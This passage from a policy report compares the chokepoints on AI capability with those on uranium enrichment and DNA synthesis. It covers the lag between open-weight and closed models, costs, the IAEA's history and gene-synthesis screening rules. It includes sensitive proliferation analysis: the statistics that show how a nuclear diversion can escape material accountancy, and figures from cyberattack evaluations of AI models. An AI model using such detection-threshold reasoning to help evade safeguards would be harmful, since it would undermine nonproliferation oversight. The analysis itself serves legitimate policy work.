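The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Its measured length depends a good deal on how researchers decide when an open-weight model has matched a closed one.

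Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as caught up if it had the higher score in at least 5% of the recalculations. That threshold is generous to the open model, and the average lag rose to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright.

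A cruder check also gives a lag of more than four months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's own data support.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so two estimates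 can differ just because researchers made them at different points in the release cycle.

The lag looks somewhat longer for hacking skills. In its July 2026 study, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could manage to those requiring more than ten years' experience in security. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

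AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. Across both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests than short tasks. The network tests also had no active defenders, so they are a poor guide to success against a well-guarded target, though this matters less for comparing models.

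The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it was released, but that it was well behind the strongest closed American models.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The House chairmen wrote in November that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. Epoch's figures don't support their claim for cyber ability as a whole. An open model can catch up early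 on one important skill while remaining half a year behind on most others, and an agency that tracked only the average would miss that early gain.

### Why the true lag is probably longer

Most of the general estimates rest on public benchmarks, which tend to make open models look stronger than they are. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on those with private questions and four to six months on those with public questions. Developers can tune their models to a test more easily when its questions are public, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. Such tuning also inflates estimates of the catch-up rate. Part of the difference between private and public benchmarks may arise because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting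 companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Unreleased models also add to the lag. Researchers measure the lag from the date a closed model reaches the public or gets a published score, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the capability is three months older than the measurements imply.

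All of these figures also measure the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched. They don't predict when open models will match today's frontier. AISI warned in July that its results could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December it had a partial answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks, the open model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while open models had become more capable.

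The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for this reason that governments should look at what Chinese models can do, not only at how far behind they are. What the models can do matters more to an agency trying to keep a particular ability from spreading, because a lag of seven months instead of four delays the agency's failure by only three months.

### The falling price of use

A copied model is useful only to someone who can afford to run it, and running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on the whole test by the price per token, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. Among the models that offered the best performance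 for their price, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which should carry little markup because any host can offer them, and then adjusted for hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. The decline was fastest for the best performance. On a test of graduate-level science, the cost of a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

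In AISI's study, one run on a simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far into the network, so its figure is not quite comparable. But on the short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, Opus still cost about 45 times as much, at $12.50 per task compared with $0.28.

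Smaller open models don't even need a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A person running one at home has no account for anyone to suspend and uses no more power than a gamer.

### Open models in ordinary business

American companies have adopted Chinese open models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to the House investigation summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Two Republican House chairmen published the results of the seven-month investigation in November 2026, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and its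 assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models and chose the three companies as illustrations, so their report can't be used to estimate what share of the economy depends on these models. It does show that a regulator would have little to act on. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, so an export or import authority would have had no sale to refuse. Anysphere presented its Composer 2 model as a rival to leading American systems and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Users can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product, and the chairmen concede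 that much of this use is hard to track. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Qwen and its relatives formed the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

One of their twelve recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would help a government find only the companies that are willing to comply.

The supply of new open models may not last. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. On Raschka's figures, though, the best American open model was only about three months behind the best Chinese one. If every Chinese company stopped publishing, open models would at first fall about three months further behind the most advanced models, and users would keep the copies they already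 had.

### What compute still limits

The strongest open models are far too big for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 14 of them, or seven if the user compresses the weights to half a byte each and accepts some loss of quality. The chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but anyone with a credit card can rent them by the hour.

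Running many copies is a bigger obstacle. A thousand of AISI's 100-million-token runs would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2, which a criminal group could afford. A million would cost $46 million and use 100 trillion tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the million runs would take Fireworks two and a half days if it processed nothing else. An operation of that size needs large data centres, and their owners would notice it.

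This limit also weakens with time. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then a year later the same million runs will cost $5 million to $9 million. But the newest abilities remain expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because the latest models are larger and reason for longer, which cancelled out the savings.

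An agency could require hosting companies and data-centre operators to verify who their customers are and to report very heavy use, whether the customer runs an open model or a closed one. This would give the agency some control over a fraud or hacking campaign that needs a hundred thousand agents working at once, but none over a person who needs one copy of the model for one afternoon.

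## Uranium enrichment: how a scarce facility became easier to build

Many AI proposals model their chokepoint on the uranium-enrichment plant, which became much smaller and cheaper within a few years of the IAEA's founding in 1957. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7% found in natural uranium. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and a practical bomb needs 80% or more. The same machines can produce either, so a state with reactors has a legitimate reason to own them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, note that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could instead make material for dozens of weapons a year. Inspectors therefore learn little from a plant's existence and have to find out what goes through it.

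### How inspectors account for uranium

An enrichment plant sorts uranium without creating or destroying any. Whatever goes in must come out as either product or waste, and this is true of the uranium-235 taken separately as well as of the total. If *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of feed, product and waste, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then

*F* = *P* + *W* and *fF* = *pP* + *wW*.

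Suppose an enrichment plant turns 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium into 100 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4.3% uranium-235 and 900 tonnes of waste at 0.3% in a year. The fuel contains 4,300 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 2,700 kg, which add up to the 7,000 kg in the natural uranium. Inspectors who measure these flows and periodically count the stock on site, a method called material accountancy, can check the operator's declarations against conservation of mass. An AI inspectorate comparing chip-hours with declared training runs would instead depend largely on logs.

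The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched above 20%). Acton reports in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that some experts consider these figures too high, because even a fairly unsophisticated state might be able to build a bomb with less.

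If the operator secretly enriches some of the uranium to weapons grade and removes 25 kg of uranium-235, the inspectors should find 6,975 kg instead of 7,000, a shortfall of 0.36%. But if the year's measurement errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.2%, or 14 kg, the measured total will often be off by 10 or 15 kg even when nothing is missing. Inspectors who accept a false alarm one year in twenty would raise the alarm at a shortfall of 1.645 × 14, or about 23 kg, and would catch the 25 kg diversion only 56% of the time. At a plant a tenth of the size, with the same percentage error, they would be almost certain to catch it.

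Inspectors also cannot check every container. If an operator has tampered with five of 100 cylinders and inspectors test 20 at random, they will miss all five about 32% of the time. Acton writes that, for both reasons, inspectors can offer only statistical confidence that nobody has diverted material.

Safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations and checks, cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material. Acton likens them to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock. They deter states that expect to be caught and punished.

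### From a mile-long building to a cafeteria

During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 3,000 stages and cost $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars, according to the Nuclear Museum. It was then the largest building in the world (National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*).

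A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas at very high speed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, compared K-25 with a small centrifuge plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces the passage.

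| | K-25 in 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Staff | About 12,000 at the peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Electricity | Nearly three times Detroit's consumption | One diesel generator |
| Cost | $6.5 billion (2010 dollars) | As little as $20 million (2014) |

The comparison somewhat overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because K-25 had a far larger output. But a state could not have just built a smaller K-25, because each diffusion stage separates so little that a plant needs thousands of them to make any weapons-grade uranium. A centrifuge separates much more, so it reduced the cost of a first bomb even more than the cost of a large arsenal.

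The centrifuge also removed most of the outward signs of enrichment. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a catering business, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion. The building can look like any other industrial facility. Material accountancy works best at small plants, which are also the easiest for a state to leave undeclared.

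### The forecasts of 1960 and the attempt at secrecy

The Manhattan Project tried enriching uranium with centrifuges but abandoned them because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, later helped Soviet engineers develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. After his release in 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

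In February 1960 analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. Their declassified study is included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). They wrote that such a plant would use a few megawatts, while gaseous diffusion needed hundreds or thousands. They thought a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to start producing weapons material, and a country with limited industry, such as Brazil, six and a half. A non-industrial country such as Egypt would need about eight years and foreign help. Union Carbide then had a team of no more than 15 people try it, and within 15 months they had built and run a working cascade, the linked set of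 centrifuges that enrichment requires.

The AEC did not own centrifuge technology. Its officials thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills and that West Germany might be slightly ahead of the United States. The Germans and the Dutch were working openly, for civilian purposes, and Brazil had already bought several centrifuges. AEC staff proposed that the allies classify the latest designs and put safeguards on centrifuge exports. They admitted that American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing. The State Department doubted that West Germany would agree, because its neighbours might take secrecy as a sign that it wanted a bomb. By 1965 the Dutch and the Germans had informal understandings with Washington to keep the technology classified, though the Germans strongly opposed a formal agreement.

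A revised Union Carbide study from 1964 estimated that an advanced country would need eight years by itself, but five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. For a country with more limited industry, the estimates were about nine and seven years. By these rough figures, keeping American work secret would delay other countries by two or three years.

The analysts put Pakistan in the group that could not develop centrifuges without help. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied blueprints while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He took them home to Pakistan and, with his European contacts, built the plant that made the fuel for the country's first bomb.

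### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Kemp drew a general conclusion from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and from once-secret American and British studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing have moved well beyond what it requires. Kemp argues that nearly any state can therefore build one without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could withhold. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that thirteen of the twenty states in Kemp's history built their enrichment plants without outside help, and that several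 of the others could have done so. Kemp thinks the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s, yet when he published his study in 2014, most nonproliferation efforts still tried to control access to sensitive technology.

If nearly every state could make the material for a bomb, something else must explain why most don't have one. Kemp argues that they don't want one enough. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and went no further. Many such states have valuable economic and security ties with the United States and face no pressing threat, so a weapon would do them more harm than good. Kemp therefore wants institutions that address motives, by easing the threats that make states want a bomb and by making leaders who seek one outcasts. An agency could help with some of this, but most of it is diplomacy between states, and inspectors can't certify that a government has lost interest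 in a bomb.

Kemp does not propose abolishing export controls. Jenkins notes that Kemp thinks they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time troubleshooting them, and can keep it from building the best designs. Kemp also says a state has to know how to run a research programme, a barrier that has little to do with trade. Libya lacked this knowledge, and Iraq may have lacked it too.

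### Why so few states built bombs

Acton thinks the cost is much higher, and that a state would have to spend at least a few hundred million dollars to develop enrichment on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs and smuggled parts. The two figures may cover different things, since Kemp's $20 million is for a small plant, while Acton includes the cost of developing the technology. Acton also relies on a 2007 estimate of Iran's costs that he calls somewhat dated. Even at his figure, most governments could afford enrichment if they wanted a bomb badly enough.

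Acton writes that most experts think terrorist groups cannot make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Cheaper enrichment increased the number of states that could make it but did little to help non-state groups, whereas anyone can download an open-weight AI model.

The spread among states has also been slow. By Acton's figures, about 110 states could make some of the equipment that nuclear facilities use, but only 14 ran enrichment plants in 2013. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so few do, and Montgomery takes up the question in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Like Kemp, he attributes this partly to weak motivation. He attributes the rest largely to a lack of competence. Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by practice and cannot write down. Montgomery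 adds that personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly.

Kemp's main example is Khan, who stole incomplete plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan gave up a simpler design to pursue the stolen one, and Kemp estimates that it took six years to complete. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Iran and Libya received the same difficult design but lacked the people who understood it.

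Khan's customers also became easier to watch, because they all needed the same parts. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of components from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation.

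That goes too far, because Pakistan got its bomb, and North Korea chose the better of Pakistan's designs and learned to make the parts at home. A government that reads this history can also avoid Khan's mistake by starting with a simple machine. Still, the case shows that much work remains after a state obtains the plans, and that buying on the black market can expose a whole programme.

### How the regime adapted

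The inspection rules that followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suited the age of gaseous diffusion. Inspectors mainly counted declared material at declared sites. Acton writes that the drafters presumably believed nobody could hide an industry of that size. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme with centrifuge components from Western companies.

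The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state may choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare more, including related work that involves no nuclear material, and must admit inspectors at short notice to places outside its declared facilities. The agency then tries to judge whether the state has any undeclared nuclear material, which is much harder than accounting for the material at a known plant. In 2014 the protocol was in force in 118 of the treaty's 184 members without nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had been able to conclude that 65 of them had no undeclared nuclear material. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but did not ratify it.

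Inspectors also began to use satellite images, published information and intelligence from member states. Acton describes this as inspectors changing from accountants to detectives. Russia objects that a government could give the agency false intelligence to justify a war, an argument that many states found persuasive after the American and British failures over Iraq in 2003. Acton thinks small centrifuge plants are almost certainly still the agency's biggest technical challenge.

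Exporting states tightened their own rules over the same period. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they had formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, did not meet between 1978 and the discovery of Iraq's programme, but then became much more active. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls. Acton thinks these efforts almost certainly slowed later secret programmes, but that their effect is shrinking as more countries make the equipment and more trade passes through middlemen. The group's guidelines are not binding, and its members took over seven years to agree on stricter terms for sales of enrichment technology.

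The IAEA's findings have often had little effect. Its board can declare that a state has broken its commitments and refer the case to the Security Council, but the rules do not specify what should happen next. The board found North Korea in breach in 1994, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. South Korea and Egypt committed significant violations, but the board did not formally find either in breach, in South Korea's case after the United States worked to protect its ally. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, before the IAEA had begun to investigate it.

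Sanctions gave other governments leverage over Iran. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium stocks in return for sanctions relief. For the first time, the IAEA also monitored uranium mines and the production and storage of centrifuge parts. This was sensible because a centrifuge plant is easy to hide but still needs a supply of uranium and machines. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment.

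### What inspectors could verify in Iran by late 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That stock would contain roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location (*IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, EconoTimes, 2026).

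Iran declared a fourth plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan.

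The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But another war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end the war, and the head of the IAEA then said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel.

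Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also wants assurances that the IAEA will keep what it learns confidential, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have no technical reason to stay away. Iran is legally obliged to admit inspectors, but a state that expects an air raid has reason to hide where its uranium is.

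The strikes destroyed the plants that outsiders knew most about and cut inspectors off from the material. Material accountancy depends on an unbroken series of counts, and the four Western governments told the board that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever Iran shows them and compare it with the figure from June 2025. They will then have to work out whether any missing uranium is under the rubble or in an undeclared building.

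## Biotechnology: oversight after DNA synthesis became cheap

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, but its members have never created a body to check whether anyone obeys it. They have agreed to report on their laboratories each year, but many do not, and a small support unit in Geneva organises their meetings. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. When DNA became cheap to make, therefore, no biological counterpart to the IAEA existed that could adapt. Companies and national governments instead built oversight around the firms that sell DNA.

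The Soviet weapons programme exposed the weakness of a ban without inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then enlarged its programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In the mid-1990s, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added an organisation to carry out inspections. Under the draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and production plants, and inspectors would have made routine visits and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

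### Why biology never got an inspectorate

Material accountancy works at an enrichment plant because uranium, unlike microbes, does not multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours if it has enough food. A government could surrender nearly all of a stockpile and soon regrow it from what was left, so inspectors could not set a meaningful threshold for how much missing material should concern them.

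The equipment is also ordinary, since the tanks that could grow bacteria for a weapon are used to make vaccines and food enzymes. The convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's work was for. Inspectors would also have far more places to visit than in the nuclear industry. States or state-owned companies run many of the world's nuclear facilities, as Acton points out, and the private ones need a licence. Biological work goes on in thousands of university and company laboratories, and few governments had a complete list of them.

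Drug companies feared that visiting inspectors would learn about valuable strains and production processes. The US government had the same concern about its biodefence laboratories, and its negotiators argued that the protocol would put secrets at risk without catching cheats. Chemical manufacturers had accepted international inspection only a few years earlier.

The American argument was partly right, since nobody can do material accountancy on germs, but inspectors can find a weapons programme in other ways. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had sweeping powers because the Security Council had imposed them on a defeated country. The protocol's inspectors would have had much weaker powers,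 because governments had to agree to them.

### The convention's talks in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's penultimate session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of a draft report. But the group works by consensus, so any member can block agreement on the rest. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about legally binding arrangements, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members.

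Countries also disagree about trade. Some importers want the right to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention commits its members to peaceful cooperation, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but it has no inspection system that they could accept in exchange.

The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. The group's mandate then expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create an advisory body on science, a mechanism for international assistance, and another working group to discuss verification,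 but no inspectors.

CBW Events also notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and credits the convention with a major role in this. That is plausible, because a ban can make a weapon shameful even if nobody checks compliance. But most states may also have found biological weapons unreliable, and nobody can separate the two causes.

### How cheap DNA changed the problem

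Sequencing DNA means reading the order of the chemical letters in a strand, and synthesizing it means making a strand with a chosen order. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, an average factor of 1.8 a year.

Writing DNA has become cheaper more slowly than reading it. Gene-length DNA cost very roughly $10 a letter around 2000 and less than 10 cents by the late 2010s, so the price of a 10,000-letter strand fell from about $100,000 to under $1,000. This hundredfold fall took nearly two decades, at a rate of about 1.3-fold a year. At a catch-up rate of 10 a year, the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls a hundredfold in two years.

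In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made live poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available DNA. The virus paralysed or killed mice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, write that the result did not surprise specialists, who had known the virus's sequence since 1981. The result changed the policy debate because the scientists had made the virus without a sample of it. Until then, a government could try to keep a virus from dangerous people by guarding the samples.

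In January 2018, a team at the University of Alberta published its synthesis of horsepox, a virus whose genome is nearly thirty times as long as polio's. A drug company that wanted a new vaccine had paid for the work, which cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Smallpox officially survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and governments had relied on guarding those collections. Critics of the horsepox work argued that guarding them would matter less once a skilled team could order a pox virus's DNA from a company.

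### How DNA suppliers became a chokepoint

Cheap DNA synthesis helped create a new place for controls. Many laboratories once made short strands of DNA on their own machines, but as prices fell they found it easier to order them from specialised companies. Those companies see which DNA each customer wants before making it.

Screening of DNA orders started as a voluntary precaution. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed screening every order. He also wanted a clearing house that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies, which no single supplier could do.

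Congress took a cruder approach that year, making unauthorised synthesis of smallpox a crime and defining the virus as anything sharing more than 85% of its gene sequence. The percentage was a proxy for danger, as a compute threshold is for AI, but it arguably covered the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

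In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a small, harmless piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The story showed that many suppliers did not screen orders consistently. Several companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent misuse and partly to influence any regulation that followed.

Falling DNA prices then made screening harder to afford, because experts had to examine each suspicious match by hand and each order brought in less money to pay them. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper system that would automatically compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, without expert review. Critics said it would be weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November the two suppliers and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis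 Consortium, whose members still follow a common screening protocol.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares several recent sets of rules and finds that they agree on the main steps a supplier should take. The supplier confirms every customer's identity and screens every order. If an order includes a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, the supplier also checks that the customer and their purpose are legitimate. Suppliers can therefore check most customers quickly and reserve the expensive investigation for a few.

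### How the rules moved from advice to obligation

The US government issued the world's first national guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, but suppliers were free to ignore it. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the main requirements had taken effect. He gave officials 90 days to produce it, and they took about 15 months longer.

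NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, divides oversight among several parties. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. A supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems with simulated attacks. Screening companies will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

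A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the polio paper.

This system resembles the certifier design for an AI agency. NIST tests the checkers instead of inspecting thousands of laboratories, and the government withholds grants from buyers who ignore the result. Because the policy is enforced through grants, it does not cover private buyers, and a supplier that serves only them can legally skip the checks. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

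*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the different combinations of scope and force that other governments have chosen.

| Place | Who would have to screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded life-science researchers | Policy issued, full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
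| United Kingdom | No one; the government advises suppliers and users to screen | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers, including private ones | Bill stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No one under national rules, though some large firms screen | No national screening policy |

The European proposal is the broadest and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. It would leave audits and enforcement to the member states, so its strictness could vary by country. An international technical standard for screening also appeared in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes it as the first negotiated globally, but no country has to adopt it.

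American rules also have some influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to meet US requirements, so the rules could plausibly reach about half of the world's orders. The figure of one half fits a law covering the whole American market better than it fits the November policy, which covers only part of it. Some support for the argument comes from China's biggest suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, which belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen even though Beijing does not require it.

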